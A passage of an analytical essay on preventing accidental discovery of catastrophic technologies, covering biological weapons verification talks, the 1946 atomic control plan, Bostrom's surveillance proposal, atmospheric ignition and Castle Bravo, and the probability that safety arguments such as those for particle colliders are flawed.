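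Deterrence also fails with people who want to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He argues that if a technology were destructive enough, deterrence would be inadequate even if every offender were certain to be caught. A law on dangerous research would therefore have to deal with these people as well as those who do not expect their work to cause harm.

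### Why uranium is easier to inspect than bacteria

Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material, track the scarce plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every nuclear bomb needs, whatever the intentions of the people holding it. Inspectors weigh the material, seal containers, film storage rooms and compare the results with the operator's records, so a loss would show up whether it came from theft or carelessness. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

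This works only while the material stays scarce. Bostrom suggests discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a method that used less energy or a smaller plant would remove an obstacle to making bombs. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for that.

Inspectors have nothing as easy to count in biology. Bacteria multiply, so a few cells missing from a freezer can become a tankful within days. The same fermenters can make vaccines, beer or weapons. The most dangerous product of an experiment may be a genetic sequence or a method, which a researcher can email abroad without removing anything from the laboratory.

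Chemistry lies between the two. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons have commercial uses, but for economic reasons companies make them in a limited number of plants. These plants need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Governments could therefore list the plants and have inspectors visit them regularly, and an unlisted plant of this kind would be suspicious. Donald Mahley, an American arms control negotiator, made this comparison in a Geneva speech, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), to explain why the United States would not accept a similar system for biology.

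### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible ways to check whether its parties were complying, and reported that some would strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events (2025), a series of reports on the convention's meetings by the analyst Richard Guthrie, nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of verification since.

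Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. Under it, governments would have declared certain facilities, and international inspectors would have visited some of them.

On 25 July 2001 Mahley announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He said the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, which often moved, opened or closed. A declared list would be an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of that. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness" and did not believe it would deter anyone. Visits could also expose trade secrets and American work on defences against germ weapons.

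Inspections could expose trade secrets and still fail to detect weapons work. An inspector in an honest drug factory might learn how much it produces and how its equipment is arranged, which a competitor would like to know, while an inspector in a dishonest factory might see the same kind of fermenters and learn nothing about the weapons work done there a month earlier.

Another of Mahley's objections is weaker when the concern is accidents. He complained that most visits would take place in countries with large biological industries, and that these were the least likely to be building weapons. Those countries also do much of the world's research, so they are a sensible place to look for accidental discoveries, although the protocol would have instructed inspectors to look for weapons programmes.

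In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger cite an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country there that did not support the protocol. An American review had found 37 problems with the text. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's biological weapons policy, wrote that it would have "embraced" the protocol. The delegations then could not even agree on a report of their work, because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States.

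The American decision ended the talks, but they might have failed even with American support. Some countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological technology, and Mahley quoted one delegation's demand that separate export control arrangements be dissolved once the protocol entered into force. The United States and its allies were unlikely to accept that.

### The talks in 2026

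The convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. It was due to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on a final report, so it continued into 2026. By February, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), there was a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group, open to every member, to discuss compliance and verification. So even if the present talks succeed, members will hold further talks about inspections before any take place.

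The members disagree about what the new group should discuss. The existing draft referred to "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations argue that no verification system works without binding rules, while others also want to consider voluntary measures. In August, the United States questioned the wording about legal force. It also wanted to limit verification to the articles that ban making or keeping biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Other countries wanted verification to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share peaceful technology.

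CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) follows the August meeting day by day. By the end of the meeting, delegations had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally. That figure overstates how close they are to agreement, since the remaining text includes decades-old disputes, such as who may refuse to export biological equipment. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block the result, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. If the whole report fails, no country has to stand by the parts it accepted.

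The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that he remained optimistic but that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

For unknown dangers, the draft's proposed scientific advisory system may matter more than its section on verification. Experts would review new developments in biology, report to governments every year and form temporary groups on particular subjects. In August the delegations agreed on several details of this system, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also notes this progress. The experts could tell governments which experiments deserve a review, though they would have no power to enter a laboratory.

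### Two weeks to find out

Suppose governments agreed on inspections, and a laboratory then created a dangerous organism without realising it. If the organism escaped two weeks later, an inspector would have had to arrive within those two weeks to prevent it.

With one visit a year on a random day, the chance that it falls within the two weeks is 14 / 365, or about 4 per cent. Twelve evenly spaced visits are about 30 days apart, so the chance that one of them does is about 46 per cent. If the inspector picked the twelve days at random, the chance would be about 37 per cent, because some visits would fall close together.

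| Visits a year | Chance of a visit in the two weeks, evenly spaced | Chance with random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 15% | 14% |
| 12 | 46% | 37% |
| 26 | nearly 100% | 64% |

Arms inspectors usually prefer surprise visits, because a cheat who knows the timetable can hide the evidence before each one. Regularly scheduled visits work better with researchers who don't know they have made anything dangerous, since they won't try to hide it. An inspectorate dealing with both groups would need both surprise and scheduled visits.

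Visiting every laboratory every two weeks would be expensive. If each visit took one inspector a day, 10,000 laboratories would require 260,000 working days a year, or nearly 1,200 full-time inspectors. Under a plan like the one Mahley criticised, inspectors would be far less likely to visit during the critical two weeks. If a country declared one in ten of its laboratories and inspectors visited one in ten of those each year, a laboratory chosen at random would have a 1 per cent chance of a visit that year, and about a 0.04 per cent chance of one during those two weeks.

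The inspector must also recognise the danger. A virologist inspecting the fish laboratory would see healthy staff, a permit for vaccine research and tubes of a fish virus. The records would contain no alarming result unless somebody had tested the altered virus on human cells. If she had a one in ten chance of suspecting the danger, twelve evenly spaced visits a year would prevent fewer than 5 per cent of such accidents (0.46 × 0.10).

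More visits cannot solve this problem. An inspector who knows no more than the researchers will usually share their mistake, and one who knows more could probably have helped sooner by reading the proposal. Visits are more useful for checking what anyone can recognise, such as whether the room is sealed or whether the laboratory is doing the experiment it described.

### Inspectors who do the research themselves

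In 1946 American officials proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with staff who would know more than the people they supervised. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, advised a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The consultants concluded that nations' promises not to build atomic weapons would be unsafe to rely on if each nation ran its own nuclear industry, even with inspectors. There would be too few inspectors, and able scientists would not want to spend their careers policing others.

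The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and operate the dangerous plants itself. Countries could run only safe activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended.

The consultants wanted any plan to be able to deal with dangers that nobody had discovered yet, and they expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to move as physics advanced. The Authority would therefore do research at the frontier, including on atomic explosives, so that it would be as likely as anyone to notice a new route to a bomb. The interesting work would also attract scientists good enough to notice one.

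The plan was probably the most serious attempt yet to answer the question of what an inspector would recognise. But the Authority's physicists could look for new dangers in atomic energy only because they knew that nearly all of them would involve uranium or thorium. A comparable authority for unknown dangers would have to work at the frontier of every science, and it would sometimes make a dangerous discovery itself. That could be safer than a discovery in a national weapons laboratory, provided the authority kept its secrets and no government controlled it.

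Even these experts misjudged where the boundary lay. They believed that operators could "denature" plutonium by leaving in isotopes that would spoil it for weapons, and that countries could then use it safely. The American government soon published a more cautious assessment. In 1962 it successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of the isotope the experts expected to spoil it.

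Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. Acheson thought these additions would do little except make Soviet agreement less likely. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, which would have left it with a monopoly in the meantime. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy all atomic weapons before discussing controls. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

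Better terms might not have saved the 1946 plan, since Stalin was already building a bomb and did not want foreigners touring his country. The plan failed largely because one side had a weapon that the other wanted. If nobody has discovered a danger yet, neither side has an arsenal to surrender, which removes one obstacle. But governments took the 1946 plan seriously because of Hiroshima, and there is no similar event to persuade them to take an undiscovered danger seriously.

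### Using national law

The Security Council can also require governments to enforce rules at home. In April 2004, soon after the world learned that Abdul Qadeer Khan had been selling centrifuge technology to other countries, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. Under the resolution, every state must prohibit private individuals and groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must also keep account of related materials, secure them, and control exports. The resolution binds all members of the United Nations, so nearly 200 governments did not have to ratify a treaty first.

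A national government is well placed to punish a laboratory for skipping a procedure because it can license the laboratory, audit its files, fine it and close it. An international body normally can't do any of these. However, the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has no inspectors and relies mainly on what governments report about their own laws, so a country can report an excellent law even if it has nobody to enforce it.

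The resolution targets hostile groups, and it defines related materials as those covered by existing treaties or arrangements or included on national control lists. The fish laboratory was not trying to make a weapon, and its materials may not have been on any list. To cover such work, the Security Council would have to adopt a different resolution requiring every state to license and review certain classes of research, whatever their purpose. The Council has the legal means to do this, but any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution, and all five have large research industries. Some governments already objected in 2004 that fifteen countries should not write laws for everyone else.

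### A bargain that enforces itself

Rival states may keep an agreement without any authority above them if each expects to lose by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a mathematical model of two competitors developing a technology that would also put others at risk. The laggard gives up work on one type of technology, and in return the leader shares its discoveries of other types. The name refers to the bargain in which countries that renounce nuclear bombs receive help with peaceful nuclear technology.

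The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but the laggard might not trust it to keep paying. If the leader stopped, the laggard could by then be too far behind to catch up. Sharing discoveries instead keeps the laggard able to compete, so it can threaten to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. That threat gives the leader a reason to keep the promise.

When the reward for being ahead is high, the bargain works only if the gap between the competitors is neither too large nor too small. A competitor that is only slightly behind has a good chance of winning, so it will want more than the leader can offer. One that is far behind poses so little threat that the leader has no reason to offer anything.

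The competitors do not need perfect monitoring, as a simpler example can show. Suppose the leader's discoveries are worth 10 units a year to the laggard over ten years, or 100 in total. Racing in secret would bring it 50 units whether or not the leader found out, but the leader would stop sharing as soon as it did:

- If the leader has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the race each year before it shares anything, the laggard can expect about 36 more units of shared discoveries. Cheating brings it about 86 units, so honesty pays better.
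- If the yearly chance is only 10 per cent, the laggard can expect about 59 more units. Cheating then brings it about 109, and the bargain fails.

A bargain like this could slow a race towards a technology that both states already fear. It is less useful against accidental discovery, because the states must name the technology that the laggard will give up. A laboratory that stumbled on that technology during permitted work would break the agreement unintentionally. The leader might also share discoveries that contain an unrecognised danger, which would spread the danger to a second country.

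### Bostrom's case for surveillance and world government

All these arrangements leave some laboratory, country or individual outside effective control. According to Bostrom, leaving nobody outside would require both "preventive policing" that could stop almost any serious crime before it happened and global governance strong enough to bind even unwilling states.

His argument for preventive policing begins with a discovery that lets an ordinary person destroy a city using materials available everywhere. If one person in a million would do it and could not be deterred, a world of 8 billion would contain 8,000 such people. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, and the authorities could not remove the materials quickly enough, so they would have to notice the preparations and step in.

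Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the video and may speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, watching the entire world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of the current cost. He thinks the system might even save money overall by preventing ordinary crime.

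Domestic policing would not be enough if even one government refused to do it. When a single release of a virus could kill billions, a country that protected its citizens' privacy too strictly would endanger everyone else. Domestic policing also would not stop states from using a new weapon themselves. Bostrom concludes that some dangers require both policing and global governance, and that together they would make it safe to continue developing most technology.

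Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build such an intrusive surveillance system if they waited for a specific danger to appear. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear war could kill them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. By contrast, a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's results within a week of their publication, leaving governments hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, though he admits that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

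He presents the danger as one reason for stronger surveillance and governance, and says the strength of that reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He leaves open whether these measures are justified overall.

### What could go wrong with it

The obvious objection is that the system could be abused. A dictator could use it to find every opponent, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands would have no foreign rivals to show its citizens a better way of living. Bostrom replies that his argument supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and he imagines both people and software supervising the officers. But cameras that can record a bomb workshop can also record a political meeting, and whoever controlled the system would decide what to look for.

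Whether the risk is worth taking depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose the system cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 to 2 per cent, but raised the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 5 to 15 per cent. It would be worth building only if devastation were more than 1.25 times as bad as the tyranny. Slightly different guesses would reverse the conclusion.

Another objection is that the system would make errors. If it detected 99 per cent of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom replies in effect that an officer could look again or ask a question before anyone was imprisoned. He also suggests that after the loss of several cities the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm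 rate ten times lower. The system would also miss about 80 plotters, too many if each could kill billions.

Constant surveillance could also hinder valuable research, because people who know they are being recorded may avoid the odd ideas that scientists need to invent vaccines and other defences. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could make people more conventional. He replies that stopping technological development would itself be a catastrophe, and that a world able to prevent misuse could let more research continue. Good vaccines or protective masks would protect people from many dangers without surveillance, but Bostrom worries most about dangers for which the defence does not arrive in time.

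The reply about research works only for misuse. Software can look for bomb-making because someone has specified what bomb-making looks like. If those in charge had wanted to, they could have used the system to stop Gerhard Schrader or the army from turning tabun into a weapon, but it could not have warned Schrader before he made tabun. Similarly, a world government could order every country to stop an experiment it knew to be dangerous, but it would license the fish laboratory if its advisers saw nothing wrong.

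Bostrom also discusses more modest measures against a limited set of biological dangers, including background checks on staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. Governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Inspectors would then have a few companies to watch rather than tens of thousands of laboratories, which would give biology something like the bottleneck that uranium provides in nuclear control. This would help most against people who order something already known to be dangerous, but the fish scientists would not be ordering anything of that kind.

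## If all states cooperated, would accidental discovery stop?

If every government shared its intelligence, kept its agreements and admitted inspectors, states would no longer race each other or hide dangerous projects, and this would prevent some accidents. But governments could still agree to run an experiment that they all wrongly believed to be safe.

### A mistake that everyone shares

Bostrom reserves his Type-0 category for mistakes of this kind. A disaster belongs in it only if nobody intended it and the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, because they wrongly thought the benefits outweighed the costs. He assumes that these people are normally responsible and have given the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny.

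Bostrom contrasts this with a race, using an altered history of the American atomic bomb project. In his version, careful calculations show a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth, and ten more years of study would settle the question. The project's leaders would want everyone to wait, but they would also fear that Hitler would not, and might test the bomb to avoid leaving Germany with a monopoly. He counts this mainly as a Type-2a danger, because rivalry would push them to accept a known risk.

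An agreement that both sides trusted would have removed the reason to hurry. In a strict Type-0 case, nobody would think to ask for one.

Bostrom thinks poor coordination might be partly to blame even if a physics experiment destroyed the planet by surprise, because officials who fund science may value curiosity more than the public does, and countries compete for prestige. Although it caused no disaster, the Large Hadron Collider comes fairly close to a case where poor coordination would not be to blame. A group of cooperating states built it together, considered the possible dangers and decided to proceed.

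### One correct calculation and one mistaken one

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the bomb project, feared that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction that spread through the air or the sea. The explosion would create temperatures like those at the centre of the sun, at which light atomic nuclei can fuse and release more energy. Robert Oppenheimer told his superior and ordered further calculations. Hans Bethe, also a physicist on the project, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work and later said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

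The physicists had to compare how fast fusion would heat a mass of air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they collided. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion heated it.

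However, the margin shrank as the temperature rose, falling to a factor of only about 1.6, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. But the report's summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that the bombs then under consideration could not reach such temperatures. Even with much larger bombs, the hot electrons would lose extra energy to light, which would help to stop the reaction.

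The three physicists nevertheless wanted more work on the subject, because their argument was complex and they had too little experimental evidence. By then the first nuclear test, in July 1945, had left the atmosphere intact. A few months after the test, Teller told Enrico Fermi that it had carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the water contains.

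The Castle Bravo bomb, tested on 1 March 1954, released 15 megatons. Its designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had predicted 6 and expected a yield between 4 and 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes, and the designers assumed that only this isotope would contribute to the explosion. The rest was lithium-7, which contributed even more.

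Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. One of the fishermen died. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The Castle Bravo designers' predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons reflected their uncertainty about the reactions they had included, but made no allowance for one they had left out. The actual yield was almost twice their upper limit. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition were more cautious, using pessimistic values instead of best estimates. But pessimism about the known reactions would not have helped if they had overlooked the one that mattered, and they conceded that a more complicated form of burning might sustain itself.

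Bostrom calls the combination of the two cases "Castle Bravissimo". If the atmosphere had been flammable, and the reason had been as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, the first nuclear test in 1945 would have killed everyone.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion is really giving the chance of disaster if its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

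P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the report's figure multiplied by the chance that its argument holds. The second is the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose the report gives a risk of one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first part is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

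| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk of disaster if it is flawed | Overall risk, when the report says one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

In the first three rows, the report's figure hardly affects the overall risk. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Replacing one in a billion with 10^-40 in the second row would still leave an overall risk of about one in a million.

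Some evidence supports the guess that one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of their papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some serious errors also never lead to a retraction. But physicists who know that the planet is at stake probably check their work more carefully than the average biomedical author.

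An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produced heat inside the Earth. The designers of Castle Bravo knew the relevant physics but left lithium-7 out of their model. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

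Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk close to zero, extra uncertainty is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other figure is higher. They also apply the formula to their own work. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion was right, the remaining 10 per cent would raise the overall risk to about one in 10 million.

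### The collider's safety case

Before the Large Hadron Collider, physicists had a similar debate about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues (1999) calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet there was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing.

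In 2005, physicist Max Tegmark and philosopher Nick Bostrom published an objection to the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, which had already been running for five years. The safety case relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, which is biased evidence because only survivors can observe it.

The safety case for the larger collider was stronger. Its critics worried mostly about black holes, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Mangano answered them with three arguments. Any tiny black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it did not evaporate, it should still keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays (fast particles from space) would already have produced similar charged black holes without harm. If it did not keep a charge, then either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or cosmic rays would long ago have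 made similar black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each of the three arguments had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But physicists share textbooks and assumptions. If one in a hundred flaws in the first argument also ruined the other two, that chance would rise to about one in 100,000.

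Ord and colleagues praise the three arguments but find the case incomplete. With 6.5 billion people then alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require an overall risk of disaster below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They see no good basis for such confidence without a further argument, and conclude that the safety report should not have been the final word. They use these numbers to illustrate their reasoning, not to estimate the danger.

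Physicists rely mainly on the natural collisions. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* says that whatever the collider will do, "Nature has already done many times over". Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* makes the same point and adds that cosmic rays reach far higher energies than the machine. This evidence depends less on untested theory than a calculation of what black holes do does. It still needs a model, because debris from cosmic-ray collisions moves fast, while head-on beam collisions can leave slow debris behind. Giddings and Mangano studied dense stars partly because such stars could stop even fast-moving debris.

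Physics World calls any appeal to "unknown unknowns" a fallacy. It compares the collider's critics to Chicken Little and argues that a calculated probability above zero is not even slight evidence of a threat. This is a good reply to someone who can't suggest how an experiment could cause harm. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody need worry about dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. But critics had suggested specific ways a collider could cause a disaster, and experts' arguments are sometimes wrong.

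Physicists can draw a better reply from the Brookhaven case. After correcting the gap, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from such machines at less than one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier limit for strangelets. A flaw in a safety argument usually doesn't make the experiment more dangerous. For the colliders, the risk of disaster given a flaw might therefore be much closer to one in a million than to one in a thousand, and the last row of the table shows how much difference that makes. Nobody has measured this risk, because there are no past collider disasters to count.

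### What cooperation changes

Cooperating states could pay several separate teams to check a safety argument before anyone acts on it. They could also run fewer experiments. Suppose ten countries each plan 50 trials of a risky experiment, and each trial has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 500 trials is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. If the countries share their results, 50 trials may be enough for all of them, which would lower the chance to about 5 per cent.

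This benefit disappears if the danger is a fixed fact of nature. Suppose scientists think there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the laws of physics make a certain experiment deadly. The first trial either kills everyone or is harmless, in which case every later trial is safe too.

| Number of trials | Risk if each trial is a separate gamble | Risk if a fixed fact of nature decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
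| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.1% |

Leaks from a sealed laboratory belong mostly in the middle column, because a valve may hold 99 times and fail on the hundredth. The ignition of the atmosphere belongs in the last column. Cooperation can only postpone a disaster of that kind unless states use the time to discover their mistake or decide never to run the experiment. If ten years of study had a 50 per cent chance of revealing the danger, waiting would halve the risk to 0.05 per cent. Waiting would also give everyone ten more years of life if the experiment turned out to be deadly.

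The Castle Bravo nuclear test was unexpectedly powerful because the lithium-7 in its fuel reacted, as it would have in any country's bomb of that design. People survived the test, and sharing the result could have spared other countries the same surprise. But those countries would also have learned how to get a bigger explosion from cheaper fuel.

Close cooperation could even make matters worse when harm is delayed. If all countries relied on one joint approval, companies could sell a harmful product everywhere at once. With separate regulators, a cautious country might keep it off the market, and doctors could then compare people who had used it with people who had not.

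### When one country stops

The benefits of restraint also depend on how many countries take part, because researchers can make the same discovery independently, as pesticide companies did with the V-series nerve agents and physicists studying fission did in 1939. Bostrom accepts a historian's judgement that without its spies in the American bomb project, the Soviet Union would have needed only another year or two to build its own bomb.

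A simple calculation shows why stopping one laboratory gains so little time. Suppose that five laboratories are working independently, and that each would need ten years on average to make a certain discovery by itself:

- With all five at work, the first discovery comes after two years on average.
- If one laboratory stops, the average rises to two and a half years.
- If four stop, it rises to ten years.
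- If all five stop, nobody makes the discovery.

Most of the gain comes from the last few laboratories to join, so an agreement among nearly all countries could achieve much less than an agreement among all of them. However, Bostrom argues that even a one-month delay could matter if a technology would do great harm every month until someone developed a defence. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would make the discovery anyway, because a scientist whose work made no difference to the timing would be wasting time and money.

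The historical cases show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. Historians notice it when several groups publish or file patents. They can't observe how much longer a discovery would have taken if its only discoverer had given up, so the known cases may make discoveries look more inevitable than they are.

### The cost of slower science

The only way to prevent every accidental discovery would be to stop research everywhere. The mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that nothing less would work, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He expected any attempt to divide subjects this way to fail within about a decade. Clancy (2024) quotes him in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* and estimates the losses from a one-year pause in science.

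Clancy's model concerns terrorists who deliberately use engineered viruses, not accidents. But it fits the case where cooperation only postpones a danger, because pausing science for a year delays the arrival of such viruses by a year. Clancy first explains the model with a parent whose child is born just as these viruses become possible. Let d be the extra chance of dying from such a virus in any year. If science continues without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger. A child who dies also never has a child, so the parent counts the death as two lost lives, and the expected loss from the extra year is 2d lifetimes.

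The benefit of a year of science arrives late, so only the grandchild receives it. Clancy estimates that higher income would raise the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125 per cent and longer life by another 0.261 per cent, a total of 0.386 per cent. Science is worth continuing if 2d is less than this total, so the break-even value of d is about 0.2 per cent a year. In his preferred, more detailed model it is 0.12 per cent, or 9.6 million extra deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people.

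Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people discussed threats to humanity. Half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-term questions. From their answers, he derives an extra risk of between 0.002 and 0.04 per cent a year, or 160,000 to 3.2 million deaths a year. Even the higher figure is a third of the break-even level, so a general pause would do more harm than good.

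The result can change if the viruses might end civilization, because the loss would then include all later generations. The specialists' forecasts of extinction were about 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figures, speeding up science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures, and only 14 of the specialists worked on biological dangers. He also discusses an economic argument for speeding up science, which is that a richer society spends more on safety, so slower growth could prolong the most dangerous period.

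These people were all forecasting dangers that someone had already imagined, so their figures do not measure how much harm an accidental discovery might do. The estimate of science's value still applies, and it suggests that delaying a single field could be sensible even where a general pause is not. If one field produced 1 per cent of the benefits of science, the break-even risk for delaying it would fall to about 0.0012 per cent a year. Even the lowest forecast would then justify a delay, if that field carried all the danger. But if governments picked the field at random, they could expect to avoid only 1 per cent of the danger while giving up 1 per cent of the benefits, which is no better than stopping all of science.

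## Which precautions work while a hazard is still unknown?

A government that cannot tell which field of research might be dangerous can still influence how researchers begin work in every field. Most regulation allows an activity until someone shows that it does harm, but for a few kinds of research, scientists and governments have treated the work as hazardous until evidence suggested otherwise. They start with small, contained trials, ask outsiders to review the plans, agree beforehand which results will stop the work, and relax the rules as harmless results accumulate.

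None of these precautions requires anyone to name the danger, but each depends on an assumption about how the danger would behave.

### Starting small

Enrico Fermi's group built the first nuclear reactor in stages at the University of Chicago in 1942. The physicists stacked uranium and graphite in layers and measured the neutrons as the pile grew, which let them predict the layer at which a chain reaction would sustain itself. On 2 December they pulled out the last control rod a little at a time, and Fermi compared each neutron reading with his prediction before he let them continue. An automatic safety rod would drop into the pile if the reading passed a set level.

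This worked because the reaction grew smoothly and Fermi had a theory of how it should grow. Other dangers behave differently:

- Some appear only above a threshold. A small lump of uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction at all, so any number of harmless trials with small lumps would be no guide to a large one.
- Some multiply. A drop of tabun hurts one chemist, but a single infected person can start an epidemic, so a trial with a virus stays small only while the virus stays inside.
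- Some take years to appear. A trial of chlorofluorocarbons in a few refrigerators would have found nothing wrong.

Harmless trials are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that n independent trials are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once p is greater than about 3 / n. After 300 harmless trials, scientists can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is below 1 per cent per trial. They would need about three million to show in the same way that it is below one in a million. For a possible catastrophe, they also have to understand why the trials were harmless.

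Containment gives officials time to reach that understanding. When they do not know what the barriers must contain, they can plan for the worst outcome that specialists find plausible. They can ask whether the product of an experiment could multiply or spread through the air, and whether anyone could stop it if it escaped.

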